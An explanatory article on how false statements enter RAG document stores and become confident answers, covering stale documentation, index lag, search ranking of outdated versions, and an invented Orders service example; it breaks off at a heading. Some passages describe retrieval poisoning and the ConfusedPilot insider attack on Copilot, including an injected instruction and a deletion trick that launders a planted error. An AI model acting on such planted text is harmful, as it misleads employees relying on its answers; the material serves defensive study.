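# Factual contamination of retrieval corpora: how wrong version numbers, endpoints and emergency procedures become confident answers

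## How an assistant answers from a document store, and what factual contamination is

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents, and a language model (a program trained to produce text) then answers a question using what the search found. Companies use it for assistants that answer from internal wikis, manuals, support tickets and runbooks, which are written steps for operating a system or responding to a fault. Such a collection is called a document store or, in research papers, a corpus or knowledge base. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026), by researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and Volkswagen, describes it as a widespread technique behind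 many industrial uses of AI.

A language model's prior knowledge, meaning what it would answer from training alone, stops at the date of its training data and does not cover a company's private pages. A document store can include newer information and private pages, and staff can edit it. But the reply then depends on those pages, which can be wrong. Lewis and colleagues conceded at the outset that any external knowledge source "will probably never be entirely factual".

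Factual contamination means that a document store contains false statements written as ordinary facts, whatever their cause. The cause can be mundane. For example, Amazon reported in March 2026 that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

### From a page to an answer

A model accepts only a limited amount of text at once. According to Anthropic's 2024 engineering guide *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a developer can give the model the whole collection, with no need for search, if it is smaller than about 200,000 tokens (word fragments), or some 500 pages. For larger collections, the software splits each document into passages, also called chunks, that it can retrieve separately.

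Passage sizes vary. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million non-overlapping passages of 100 words each. OpenAI's *Vector Stores* documentation lists a default of 800 tokens, with 400 tokens shared between neighbouring passages. With that much overlap, nearly every sentence in a long document appears in two passages, so a false sentence usually enters the index twice.

Cutting documents into passages also removes context. Anthropic gives the example of a passage that includes the words "the company's revenue grew by 3%" but not the company's name or the quarter, which appeared elsewhere in the filing. In a technical manual, the lost context might be the heading that limits the instructions to one version of the product.

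The software then indexes the passages. A second, smaller model converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects have similar embeddings. The software stores the embeddings in a database built for comparing them. OpenAI's hosted service splits, embeds and indexes files automatically when someone uploads them. None of these steps checks whether the text is true.

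When a user asks a question, the software computes an embedding for the question too and compares it with every passage, or with a shortlist that a faster approximate method picks out. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the comparison as

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where Q is the question, T is a passage, f_Q and f_T are the models that produce the two embeddings, and Sim is a measure of closeness. A common choice for Sim is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as arrows in space.

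An example in OpenAI's documentation shows that such a score measures how close two texts are in subject. For the question "When did we go to the moon?", a sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65%, although it shares no words with the question. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 28%, although it shares more words with the question than either of the other two sentences in the example. The score is therefore better than a count of shared words at finding relevant text, but it doesn't measure accuracy. A sentence dating the landing to July 1968 would be on the same subject, and nothing in the formula would lower its score for the wrong year.

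Embeddings are known to handle exact identifiers poorly. In Anthropic's example, a search for the error code "TS-999" may return passages about error codes in general and miss the one that contains that string. Many systems therefore also run a keyword search, usually BM25, and merge the two rankings. Some add a reranker, a model that rescores a long list of candidate passages against the question. Anthropic reranked 150 candidates and kept 20.

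The system passes only the k highest-ranked passages, called the top-k, to the language model. Lewis and colleagues trained with 5 or 10 passages. OpenAI's search returns up to 10 results by default and 50 at most, and Anthropic found that 20 passages worked better than 5 or 10 in its tests. A false passage can affect the answer only if it ranks in the top-k, where the model receives it in the same form as every other passage.

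The software then combines instructions, the top-k passages and the user's question into the prompt, the text that the model receives. One template printed in *RAG or Learning?* (2026), a study of how models cope with facts that change, tells the model to answer "using ONLY the retrieved factual statements". It puts the passages under the heading "Retrieved Facts", which presents whatever the search returned as fact. It also forbids explanations and citations. The researchers wanted short answers that they could score, so a commercial product may word its prompt differently.

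Finally, the model writes its reply. In OpenAI's file search tool, the model itself triggers the search when a question seems to call for it, and its reply includes citations, each naming the file that part of the answer draws on. These citations show where a statement came from, which helps a reader who knows that the cited file is out of date, but other readers will open the file, find the same false statement, and take the match as confirmation.

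### What counts as contamination

The definition deliberately covers false statements from any cause. Some are stale, meaning they were true when written but no longer apply. Others are typing or scanning errors. Still others come from poisoning, in which someone inserts false text so that the system will retrieve and repeat it. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, a benchmark for damaged document stores, point out that real collections accumulate errors well before anyone attacks them. The wrong text often remains fluent and authoritative, and a model that receives it cannot determine from the sentence alone whether the error comes from age, carelessness or malice.

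Zou and colleagues studied deliberate contamination. They argue that for a planted passage to work, the search must return it among the top-k results for the target question, and the model must produce the false answer when given that passage. An honest mistake does harm under the same two conditions. An attacker has to work to meet them, but an old manual page may meet both without anyone trying, because its author wrote it to answer exactly the question the user is now asking.

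People often confuse contamination with hallucination, in which the model produces content that its sources do not support. The literature usually divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which cannot be verified from it. An answer that repeats a false page is neither, because the page supports it. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, treats hallucination and factuality as separate matters. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) does the same, following a proposal by Augenstein and colleagues that hallucination depends on whether the response matches the evidence the model should have used, while judging factuality requires an outside reference. A tool that catches invented content will therefore miss an answer copied from a bad page, and even a wiki without errors will not stop a model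 from inventing content.

Training-data poisoning is a different problem because it changes the model itself. An attacker corrupts the text the model learns from, which damages its weights, the numbers set during training. Contamination of a document store leaves the weights unchanged. An experiment by Lewis and colleagues shows how much a model's answers can change even when its weights stay the same. They asked one trained model about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, with questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" The model first used the 2016 edition of Wikipedia as its document store, then the 2018 edition.

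| Document store | Correct for 2016 office-holders | Correct for 2018 office-holders |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| Wikipedia, December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Lewis and colleagues rightly presented this as an advantage, because replacing the index updates the system without new training. But an old index also makes a system name people who have left office. The model in that experiment was small by present standards, and later models have far more prior knowledge about such questions, so the percentages describe systems from 2020. Fixing an error still requires someone to correct the page and index it again, because retraining the model would not change the page. Zou and colleagues observe that it is hard to corrupt a model released by a company such as Meta or Google, whereas an insider can write to an enterprise's private document store.

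Prompt injection, the third related problem, also works through text that reaches the model, but that text includes a sentence telling the model to output something or to ignore its other instructions. Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors caught injected instructions at a very high rate with few false alarms. Such detectors can look for text addressed to a model, which is unusual in a document, but a wrong version number provides no similar clue.

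Runbooks are a little harder to distinguish from injected orders, since they consist almost entirely of commands. But those commands are written for an engineer, and a bad runbook is false because it wrongly implies that they are the right steps in the right order. If an AI agent with access to the live system carries out the steps itself, a false runbook can do as much damage as an injected order, and any filter that searches for injected orders will still classify it as documentation.

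### Why an answer can be faithful and false

Faithfulness is agreement between an answer and the passages from which the model wrote it. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a typical way to measure it. A program breaks the answer into separate statements and checks whether each one follows from the retrieved text. The score is the share that pass:

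faithfulness = passed / (passed + failed)

In the paper's example, the retrieved passage describes Einstein's childhood in Germany, so statements in the answer that mention Barcelona and Spain fail. If the passage had wrongly placed his childhood in Barcelona, the same procedure would pass statements that mention Barcelona and fail those that mention Germany. An answer with three claims, each copied from a false page, scores 3/3.

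Checking the answer against more than the handful of retrieved passages does not always fix this. *Listen to the Context* (2025), a study of question answering about climate, computes faithfulness from the retrieved passages, then computes a separate factuality score by searching the whole knowledge base for evidence on each claim. The paper explicitly assumes that the knowledge base contains the relevant knowledge, and therefore counts a response that is faithful to it as factual. That may be fair for a carefully curated collection, but an outdated page in a company wiki is part of the knowledge base and can turn up as evidence for its own error.

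The confidence method in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation* has a similar limitation. It selects passages that probably come from the correct source, then estimates whether the answer is consistent with them. Both steps help against irrelevant passages and invented content, but neither checks whether the correct source is accurate. Checking a version number would require an outside reference, such as the software running in production.

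A model that relies on retrieved documents can lose most of its accuracy when those documents are false. Yang and colleagues gave five models 700 four-choice exam questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered 42.3% correctly with no documents and 98.6% with accurate ones. When the documents contained a plausible wrong answer in place of the right one, its accuracy fell to about 27%, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. The model's reliance on documents caused both the gain and the loss. Llama was the weakest of the five models, while Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant, kept about 75%. The test was also severe because the search could return only falsified documents, and the researchers warn against reading the figures as failure rates for any real document store.

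A model that overrides a false page becomes more truthful but, by the formula above, less faithful. *When Context Misleads* (2026) treats this as a trade-off and proposes that a system weigh the user's request, the retrieved text and the model's own memory case by case. A developer who rewards faithfulness, usually for the good reason that it keeps the model from making things up, also rewards the model for accurately copying mistakes.

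### An invented example: the Orders service

The following company and all its details are invented. It runs a service called Orders, and its wiki has two pages about that service, one current and one old.

| | Current page | Old page |
|---|---|---|
| Client library | Version 5.2 | Version 4.8 |
| Endpoint | The new endpoint | An endpoint that the company has retired |
| Database failover | Stop writes on the old primary, then promote the replica | Promote the replica, then stop writes on the old primary |

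The client library is the code that other programs include to talk to Orders, and the endpoint is the network address they use to reach it. Failover is the emergency procedure for switching from the primary, the database that accepts changes, to the replica, a standby that copies those changes. Promoting the replica makes it the new primary. If the engineer promotes the replica before stopping writes, both databases may accept changes for a while and can end up with different orders in them. Stopping writes first ensures that only one database accepts changes at any moment.

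Facts of this kind make good test cases for contamination because they are short and exact. An error may involve only two digits or the order of two steps. A summary of a travel policy can be roughly right, but an answer of 4.8 is wrong if the correct value is 5.2.

They are also specific to one organisation, so a model lacks the prior knowledge that can protect it from false pages in most published tests. Yang and colleagues note that their exam questions probably appear in the models' training data, and the five models answered between 42% and 87% of them correctly without any documents. No model learned the Orders endpoint in training, so only another passage could contradict the old page.

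Each of these facts would look just as plausible if it were wrong. Version 4.8 is a well-formed version number, a retired address has the same format as a working one, and the failover steps look competently written in either order.

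## How wrong statements enter a document store and why they stay

The old Orders page was correct when its author listed version 4.8. It became wrong when the team released version 5.2 and described the new version elsewhere. Of the ways wrong statements enter a document store, going out of date is the easiest to measure, because researchers can compare documentation with the code it describes.

### Statements that stop being true

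*Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2022) describes a tool that collects the names of functions, variables and other code elements from a project's README and wiki. The tool flags a reference as outdated if the name appeared in the source code when someone last updated the document but no longer does. In glog, a Google logging library, developers renamed a build setting in June 2018 but left the old name in an installation guide. After the researchers reported the outdated name, a maintainer deleted the guide.

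They ran the tool on the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, a public host for source code, and on Google's 2,279 projects there.

| | Popular projects | Google projects |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated references | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Documents with at least one | 19.2% | 9.7% |
| Projects with at least one | 28.9% | 5.4% |
| Average time out of date so far | 4.7 years | 4.2 years |

Most references were correct, but the outdated ones had been wrong for more than four years on average. Of 800 popular projects, 82.3% had contained an outdated reference at some point in their history.

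These rates cover only names that no longer exist in the code. A page can give the wrong timeout, or the right commands in the wrong order, while every name on it still exists. The tool also raises false alarms, for instance on change logs that mention deleted functions on purpose. When the researchers reported suspected errors to 15 active Google projects, four responded positively, four called the report a false positive and seven had not replied. The true rate of decay could therefore be higher or lower than the rates in the table.

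AI coding assistants typically read a developer-written instruction file at the start of every session, so an outdated line reaches the model without having to rank well in a search. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran the same tool on 612 of these files from 356 repositories (each holding a project's code and its history). The tool flagged outdated references in 23.0% of the repositories, but only 1.27% of all references were flagged. A manual check confirmed only 32 of 50 flagged references, and Treude and Baltes call the result a feasibility signal rather than a precise measure of prevalence.

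*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) reports a check, made on 18 October 2026, of whether the file paths in 367 instruction files from popular repositories still existed. In the median file that contained any paths, 22% of them did not exist. The figure fell to 9.5% when the count excluded bare file names and folders that projects don't normally store in the repository. A missing path doesn't prove that an instruction is wrong, and the author calls the check exploratory.

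The same paper includes a simple model of how small rates add up. Suppose that each piece of knowledge behind a task is stale with probability s, independently of the others. A task that draws on k pieces then rests on at least one stale piece with probability

1 − (1 − s)^k

With s at 5% and k at 5, that comes to 23%. The formula's main weakness is that it assumes independence. In the popular projects that Tan and colleagues studied, documents averaged about 21 references, of which 3.9% were outdated. The formula predicts that 57% of such documents would contain at least one outdated reference, but the measured share was 19.2%. Outdated references evidently cluster in pages that are neglected or long. An assistant's users would then see less stale text than the formula predicts on most subjects, and much more when they ask about a service whose pages nobody maintains.

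Some documentation changes too fast for an annual review. The main repository of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, held 11,037 documents in October 2024 and 3,628 a year later, according to *Still Fresh?* (2026), a study of how search benchmarks age. A company that copied the repository in 2024 and never updated its copy would still be searching thousands of files that the project has since removed or merged.

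AI agents now write much of the code that documentation has to describe. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) examined 29,669 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that agents wrote between December 2024 and August 2025. In 63.2% of them, the agent changed code but no documentation file. This figure is hard to interpret alone because many changes need no new documentation, the study has no comparison with human-written pull requests, and it did not cover wikis kept outside the repository.

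When an agent changed a code file without updating documentation, a later change to that file included documentation within 90 days only 24% of the time. The figure was 48% for files whose first change did include documentation. Part of this gap exists because some projects document more than others, but a gap of about 19 percentage points remained between files in the same repository.

### Slips, conversions, drafts and duplicates

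Other statements are wrong from the day they enter the store. In *AutoTSG*, Shetty, Bansal and colleagues (2022) sorted 428 comments by Microsoft engineers on troubleshooting guides, the company's written steps for diagnosing and fixing service faults. About 11% of the comments reported incorrect content, 6.5% outdated content, 13% broken links and 7% empty pages. These are shares of comments, not of guides, and 86% of the comments came with a thumbs-down, so they mostly record what annoyed people.

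The distinction between "incorrect" and "outdated" is also unclear. One comment filed under "incorrect" was only that the steps didn't work. An engineer who discovers this during an incident usually can't tell whether the author mistyped a command or the service changed afterwards.

In *StepFly*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2025) had two people review each of 92 Microsoft guides line by line, so they did not depend on complaints to find errors. Database queries accounted for 27.2% of the problems they found, most often because the query contained fixed values such as a time range. An engineer might solve an incident, paste the working query into the guide, and leave in that night's time range. The query would still run for the next engineer but return data from the wrong period.

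Typing errors, such as 5.3 instead of 5.2 for the Orders client, leave even less trace. Scanning software can also misread a digit. File conversion can drop the strikethrough that marked a line as cancelled, or flatten a table so that a value ends up beside the wrong heading. The Microsoft guides included screenshots and text in Word and OneNote files. Shetty and colleagues recommended converting everything to one standard format, which the company was already enforcing. A common format makes guides easier to find and review, but a fault in the converter can damage every page with the same layout.

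Drafts get into the index because indexing software takes whatever files are in the folder. One Microsoft engineer complained about a guide that contained only a to-do note. That guide couldn't mislead anyone, but a half-finished draft might contain an example endpoint that its author meant to replace. Once the software splits the draft into passages, the passage with the endpoint may not include the word "draft" from the top of the page.

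Duplicate documents start to disagree when someone edits only one of them. Tan and colleagues found a project that kept all its documentation both in the wiki and beside the code. Instruction files for coding assistants can have the same problem, because different assistants look for different file names. The repositories examined in *Superintelligent Software Engineering* had a median of two such files. Across the sample, the median AGENTS.md file had gone 17 days without an update, compared with 124.5 days for CLAUDE.md. Some of the files only point to another file and need no editing, which may exaggerate the difference.

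### Machine-written documentation

Writing troubleshooting guides by hand takes engineers a lot of time, so companies have a reason to automate it. *FixItFlow* (2026) describes a system that extracts data from raw incident records, cleans it, analyses its meaning and writes a structured guide. If engineers followed an assistant's wrong advice during an incident, the record could contain that advice, and the guide might present it as established procedure.

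*Operational Runbooks as Living Documents* (D'Antonio, Xie and Guo, 2026) covers 17 weeks of a more cautious arrangement at Amazon Web Services. After each incident, a tool compared the assistant's earlier guidance with the steps that had resolved the problem and flagged possible gaps in the runbooks. Engineers wrote every update themselves, and each one went through the usual review. The collection grew from 57 to 78 documents, and its word count rose by 36%.

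The researchers measured changes in wording and did not check whether the statements were true. The share of verbs that were imperative fell by 23%, and vague words such as "may" and "likely" became about 10% more frequent. The researchers explicitly decline to say whether such shifts make documentation better or worse. The study therefore shows how quickly a runbook collection can grow with machine assistance, but it gives no error rate for the added text.

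Machine-written text is usually fluent and well organized. A false sentence in it may have come from an outdated page that the search returned, a faulty incident record, or the model's prior knowledge. Unless whoever saved the text recorded how it was produced, a later reader will probably assume that a colleague wrote and checked it.

### Deliberate edits

An insider often needs no special access to add false text. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from a company's documents. The study assumed an employee who can save a document in a shared company folder but cannot change anyone else's files. Outsiders can also add text to some collections, such as Context Hub, a public source of software documentation for coding agents.

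In their example, a sales manager called Alice writes a true report of rising sales at an invented company. Eve, who works in her division, saves a false report of falling sales. When an executive asked about sales, Copilot presented both versions with a link to each. RoyChowdhury and colleagues call this a failed attack, because the executive would see the contradiction and look into it. (In the answer that they print, Eve's percentage declines appear beside Alice's dollar amounts. They don't comment on this, so it may be a slip in transcription.)

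The researchers had to add an instruction addressed to the assistant to keep Alice's report out of the answer. That is prompt injection, so the result is weak evidence of what false facts do by themselves. Without it, however, the attack failed only because Copilot also retrieved the true report. If the search had returned only Eve's document, the executive would have seen no contradiction.

### Telling an accident from an attack

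The similarity score that ranks passages doesn't depend on why a statement is wrong. An index may also store file names, authors and dates, but these are weak clues to whether a statement is true. Even dates, the most tempting of these clues, can mislead, because an old page isn't necessarily more likely to be wrong. In *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, files that had missed more code changes since their last update did not have more broken paths; the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.15. A recent date shows only that someone saved the file, perhaps to fix a heading or convert the format.

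A person investigating an error can also check the rest of the page for signs of whether it was planted or is out of date. An attacker writes for a chosen question, so a planted page may be current in every detail except the one that matters. An old page tends to contain several errors that all fit the same earlier date. The version, endpoint and failover steps on the old Orders page all date from before the change, which would suggest decay, although a careful attacker could imitate that pattern by restoring an old page.

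Finding the same error on several pages is only weak evidence of an attack. Attackers may plant several passages for one question, as Zou and colleagues did in *PoisonedRAG*, but ordinary duplication also repeats errors. The wording of the copies may help a little in telling the two apart. Accidental duplicates usually match almost word for word because someone copied a file, so several independently phrased pages that all support one odd claim deserve a closer look. Machine-written summaries make wording a less reliable clue, since an assistant can rephrase the same honest mistake each time someone asks.

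A document's wording reveals an attacker mainly when it includes instructions to the assistant, as in the successful ConfusedPilot tests. Eve's first report was an ordinary business memo with false figures and no such instructions. An honest colleague working from the wrong spreadsheet could have written the same thing.

### Why a correction may not reach the answer

Correcting or deleting a page changes the original document, but the assistant may be answering from something else, such as a copy the search software made earlier. RoyChowdhury and colleagues removed information and then asked Copilot the same question repeatedly. The table shows how long the removed information kept appearing, both in ordinary answers and in new documents they asked Copilot to write.

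| What the researchers removed | In ordinary answers | In newly written documents |
|---|---|---|
| False text, leaving the document in place | 74 seconds | 39 seconds |
| The whole false document | 42 seconds | No document produced |
| Genuine text, leaving the document in place | 183 seconds | 143 seconds |
| The whole genuine document | 164 seconds | No document produced |

The researchers say the delay occurs because Copilot searches an index that it refreshes at intervals, rather than the live files. New documents also take time to affect its answers. In the tests that added an instruction to the false report, the new document changed Copilot's answers after 74 seconds when the folder held 100 genuine documents on the subject and one false one. With 500 genuine and 50 false documents, it took 406 seconds.

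Three minutes is a short time for a company wiki, but it may matter to an engineer during an outage. The misleading citation is a more awkward problem. In the printed example, Copilot still reported the false decline after Eve had deleted her file. The answer named Alice as the author and linked to an error page. A user who tried to check the source would have found nothing and might well have blamed Alice.

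These timings come from a preprint that still has a "needs rewritten" note in the heading of its section on deleted documents. They describe Copilot as it was in 2024, and Microsoft can change a hosted product without notice, so they may not match its current behaviour. The Stack, a technology news site, asked Microsoft to comment on the findings and published no reply.

Other arrangements can keep a copy for much longer. Microsoft 365 connectors let other companies' AI applications read Microsoft 365 files. According to Microsoft's guidance, some connectors fetch the content when a user asks, while others copy it into the outside company's own index to make searching faster. When the content is copied, correcting the original file doesn't change answers until the next synchronisation. If synchronisation fails and nobody notices, the old text stays in use indefinitely.

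People also make copies. In the TechRadar opinion article *The accountability gap behind one of AI's biggest risks*, the head of the content-software company Storyblok describes firms that update a policy in one system and leave it wrong in three others. He has a product to sell, but many people who have worked in a large organisation will recognise the problem. Statements can also go out of date again after someone has fixed them, as happened to 1.3% of the references that Tan and colleagues traced through the history of popular projects.

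### When an answer becomes a second source

Suppose an engineer asks the assistant which client library version Orders needs, and the assistant answers 4.8, based on the old page. The engineer pastes the answer into a new wiki page called "Orders upgrade notes". The store now has two pages that give 4.8 and one that gives 5.2. A search that favours recent pages would rank the new page above the correct one. If someone later deletes the old page, the notes remain, and nothing in them shows that the version number came from it.

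RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe the same sequence as a way to spread a planted error. An employee saves Copilot's false answer in a new report, the attacker deletes the original document, and the assistant later draws on the report to answer other employees. They combined two of their attacks to show that this is possible, but did not measure how often employees save answers or how often saved answers reappear in later ones.

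In Office 365 IT Pros' *Will Microsoft 365 Copilot Errors and Hallucinations Eventually Corrupt the Microsoft Graph?* (2024), Tony Redmond describes asking Copilot about a command that removes email. Copilot answered that a "soft delete" moves messages to the Deleted Items folder, but they go to a hidden recovery folder. Redmond could not find the error in any of the four sources Copilot cited, and concluded that it came from the model. He then saved the answer as a page and corrected the error on that page. When he asked again in different words, Copilot repeated the error and cited the corrected page.

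The corrected page contained the right answer, so it did not cause the second error. The model may have relied on its prior knowledge and cited a page that contradicted its answer. Copilot may also still have been reading the uncorrected text because of index delay, as Redmond doesn't report how long he waited. He worries more that less careful users will save such answers without reading them, until Copilot has many files to cite for the same mistake. That worry is reasonable, but he offers no measurements to support it.

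De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026) counted documentation that agents failed to update, and D'Antonio and colleagues (2026) recorded how a runbook collection grew with machine suggestions. Estimating the size of the loop would require following machine-written sentences from saved pages into later answers, which neither study did. The Amazon workflow does include a safeguard that a pasted answer lacks. Before anyone changed a runbook, its tool compared the assistant's guidance with the steps that had actually ended the incident.

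## Why search returns the wrong page or the wrong version

When both Orders pages are in the document store, the answer depends first on which one the search ranks higher, but the two pages are about equally similar to almost any question about Orders.

### How cosine similarity ranks two versions of a page

If q is the embedding of the question and p the embedding of a passage, each a list of n numbers, their cosine similarity is:

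cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) / (|q| × |p|)

The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. |q| and |p| are the lengths of q and p, each calculated as the square root of the sum of the list's squared numbers. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. The first two represent the subject and the third represents the product version. A question that doesn't mention a version might be (8, 6, 0). If the old page is (9, 5, 1) and the current page is (9, 5, −1), both score 0.986, because the zero in the question cancels the only number that differs. If slightly different wording makes the current page (9, 4, −1) instead, its score drops to 0.970 and the old page ranks first, for a reason unrelated to the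 version.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often search returns an outdated version of a fact. It used 468 facts from Wikidata that had changed at least once between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. The store held every version of each fact as a one-sentence statement, and the questions asked for the current value. Embedding search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions, and a statement about the wrong fact first for less than 1%. The store held about 2.1 statements per fact, so choosing among a fact's versions at random would have done about as well.

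The test was harder than many real searches because the year of each statement was available only as metadata, outside the text that the search compared, whereas a real page often includes a date. The current version was still usually near the top, since the first five results included both a current and an outdated statement for 97% of the questions.

### How poorly embeddings separate numbers

Including a version number in the question helps less than one might expect, because embeddings represent numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models scored the correct answer higher 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For numbers with one decimal place, such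 as 5.2 and 4.8, the average was 51.5%.

This task requires a model to compare sizes, which is harder than recognising the same number in two places, so the results don't measure how often a search for "version 5.2" would find the page for 5.2. A second experiment by Deng and colleagues is closer to that case. They wrote 1,000 versions of a sentence about a shareholder, changing only the size of the holding, from 1 to 1,000, and compared the embeddings of sentences with neighbouring numbers. Almost all the similarity scores were close to 1. When they embedded the numbers alone, the scores were more spread out. They conclude that the subject of the sentence takes up most of the embedding's capacity.

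Models often split a number such as 8.67 or 3,035 into several tokens, which may explain part of the difficulty. But writing numbers out as words helped only slightly, so splitting can't be the whole explanation. The experiments tested only single synthetic sentences about finance. In a passage of several hundred words, the additional text around each number would probably weaken its effect further.

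Configuration values behave similarly. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, describes a service that moves from port 8000 to port 8080. He scored 98 pairs of statements by cosine similarity. Statements in which a value had changed averaged 0.812 against the original, while rephrasings that kept the value averaged 0.800. These averages come from only 22 and 32 pairs, so their order means little. The overlap in scores matters more, because even at the best cut-off he could find, a third of the pairs classed as restatements were something else. Yadav sells a product designed to solve this problem, and his tests are small.

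Emergency procedures depend on small words as well as numbers. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), inserting "not" into a long sentence about research funding left its similarity to the original at 0.98. The example covers only one sentence and one embedding model, but a runbook step and its prohibition could differ by the same word. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists negation and swapping subject and object among the changes this kind of matching fails to detect. According to its title, training a model to notice such differences makes it worse at searching new material.

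Cosine similarity also can't express that one thing falls within another. *TEMPS* (2026), a paper on searching by date, points out that the formula gives the same score whichever text comes first. A passage about all of 2020 may answer a question about one day that year, but a passage about one day doesn't answer a question about the year. The same applies to a page for "all 5.x releases" and a page for 5.2 alone.

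### What keyword search repairs

Keyword search with BM25 scores a passage by the question words it contains, giving rare words the most weight. An error code or host name may appear on only two pages in the store, so matching it raises a passage's score a lot. *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (2025) uses BM25 partly because component identifiers and the names of procedural steps tend to appear verbatim in technical manuals.

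*From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach, 2026) compared search methods on 23,088 questions about 7,318 financial documents. The table shows how often each method put the right document in its first five results.

| Search method | Right document in the first five |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | 58.7% |
| Keywords (BM25) | 64.4% |
| Both, merged | 69.5% |
| Both, then a reranker | 81.6% |

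Keyword search had an advantage here because the benchmark's questions had been rewritten to include details such as the company and the report year. An engineer searching during an outage is unlikely to include that much detail.

Merging the two methods is called hybrid search. Akarsu and colleagues used reciprocal rank fusion, a common formula that ignores the scores and uses only each document's position in the two lists:

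fused score = 1 / (60 + embedding rank) + 1 / (60 + keyword rank)

According to *PILLAR* (2026), Elasticsearch, OpenSearch, Weaviate and Azure AI Search have built-in hybrid search, but many simple RAG systems still use embeddings alone. The paper also cites an Anthropic test in which adding BM25 cut the rate of failed searches from 3.7% to 2.9%.

Keyword search and embedding search tend to fail on different questions. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well each finds the source files that a described code change would affect. One change concerned a function called reset_index. When the description used the code's own terms, keyword search ranked the right file first and embedding search ranked it seventh. With the developer's original title, which included the words "DOC" and "docs", keyword search favoured documentation files and ranked the right file eighth,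 while embedding search ranked it first. Nothing the researchers tried could predict which method would do better on a given question, but a fixed combination of the two did better than either alone.

Keyword search doesn't help when the question contains no word that separates the two versions. In Murshed's test, BM25 ranked an outdated statement first for 59% of the questions, slightly more often than embeddings did. Both Orders pages contain "Orders", "client" and "library", and an engineer who asks which version to use can't supply the number that would find the right page. If the engineer writes "we're on 4.8, is that still right?", keyword search is more likely to rank the old page first because the question contains the old version number.

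Hybrid search doesn't reliably rank the current page first either. Suppose it combines rankings by reciprocal rank fusion with a constant of 60. If embeddings rank the old page first and the current page second, and keywords rank them the other way round, each page scores 1/61 + 1/62 and they tie. If both methods rank the old page higher, the combined ranking does too.

### How splitting removes a page's scope

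A person who opens the old Orders page might see a "deprecated" banner at the top, or a line limiting the page to version 4, but that text usually appears only once. After the software splits the page, the banner is in the first passage and the failover steps may be in the fourth. Overlap between neighbouring passages carries the banner a little further, but not to the end of a long page. *Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026) describes the same problem in long sections without subheadings, where a search may return one or two passages from the middle and miss the definitions at the start or the conditions at the end.

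Such labels help when they reach the model. Yadav found that removing a textual marker from an earlier version of his test lowered the accuracy of ordinary RAG by up to 14 percentage points. He removed it to make the comparison fair, since a system could otherwise identify the old value by reading its label. A splitter accidentally removes the same kind of label when it separates a banner from the text below it.

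Splitting can hurt keyword search too. When Xue and colleagues split source files into pieces of 1,000 characters for both methods, embeddings led BM25 by 0.121 on a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1. When BM25 indexed whole files, the lead fell to 0.034. One likely reason is that the words of a description are often spread across a file, so no single piece contains enough of them.

Shortened names can also make search return an outdated version. Writers tend to give a full name once and then write "the service" or "the client". Murshed simulated this by keeping the full name only in the first statement about each fact and shortening it in later ones. Embedding search then ranked the current version first for 11% of questions, down from 46%, and BM25 did so for 6%, down from 40%. The first statement was also the oldest, so the only text that matched the full name in the question was out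 of date. A company wiki could easily have the same pattern if the original page gives a service's full name and later release notes use a short form.

Several methods add text to each passage before indexing to restore the missing context. Akarsu and colleagues had a language model write a short introduction for each document, which raised the success rate of embedding search by 2.8 points. *StrucChunk* (2026), a method for legal documents, instead adds the passage's position in the hierarchy of headings, which software can extract without a language model. For the Orders page, this would preserve the version if the author had put it in a heading.

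*Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) found that searches often took text from the wrong document when many documents shared standard legal wording, and that adding a summary of the document to every passage greatly reduced this. Generic summaries worked better than ones written around key legal details. That makes sense for telling one contract from another, but generic summaries of the old and current Orders pages could be identical, so the added text has to state the version to keep them separate. Added context can also make passages within one document harder to tell apart, according to *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026).

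Wikis and document systems often keep earlier versions of a page in their history. *ContextNest* (2026) warns that a search system that indexes the underlying storage may return those versions alongside the current one. The earlier versions would have no deprecation banner, because they were current when someone saved them.

### VersionRAG: recording versions explicitly

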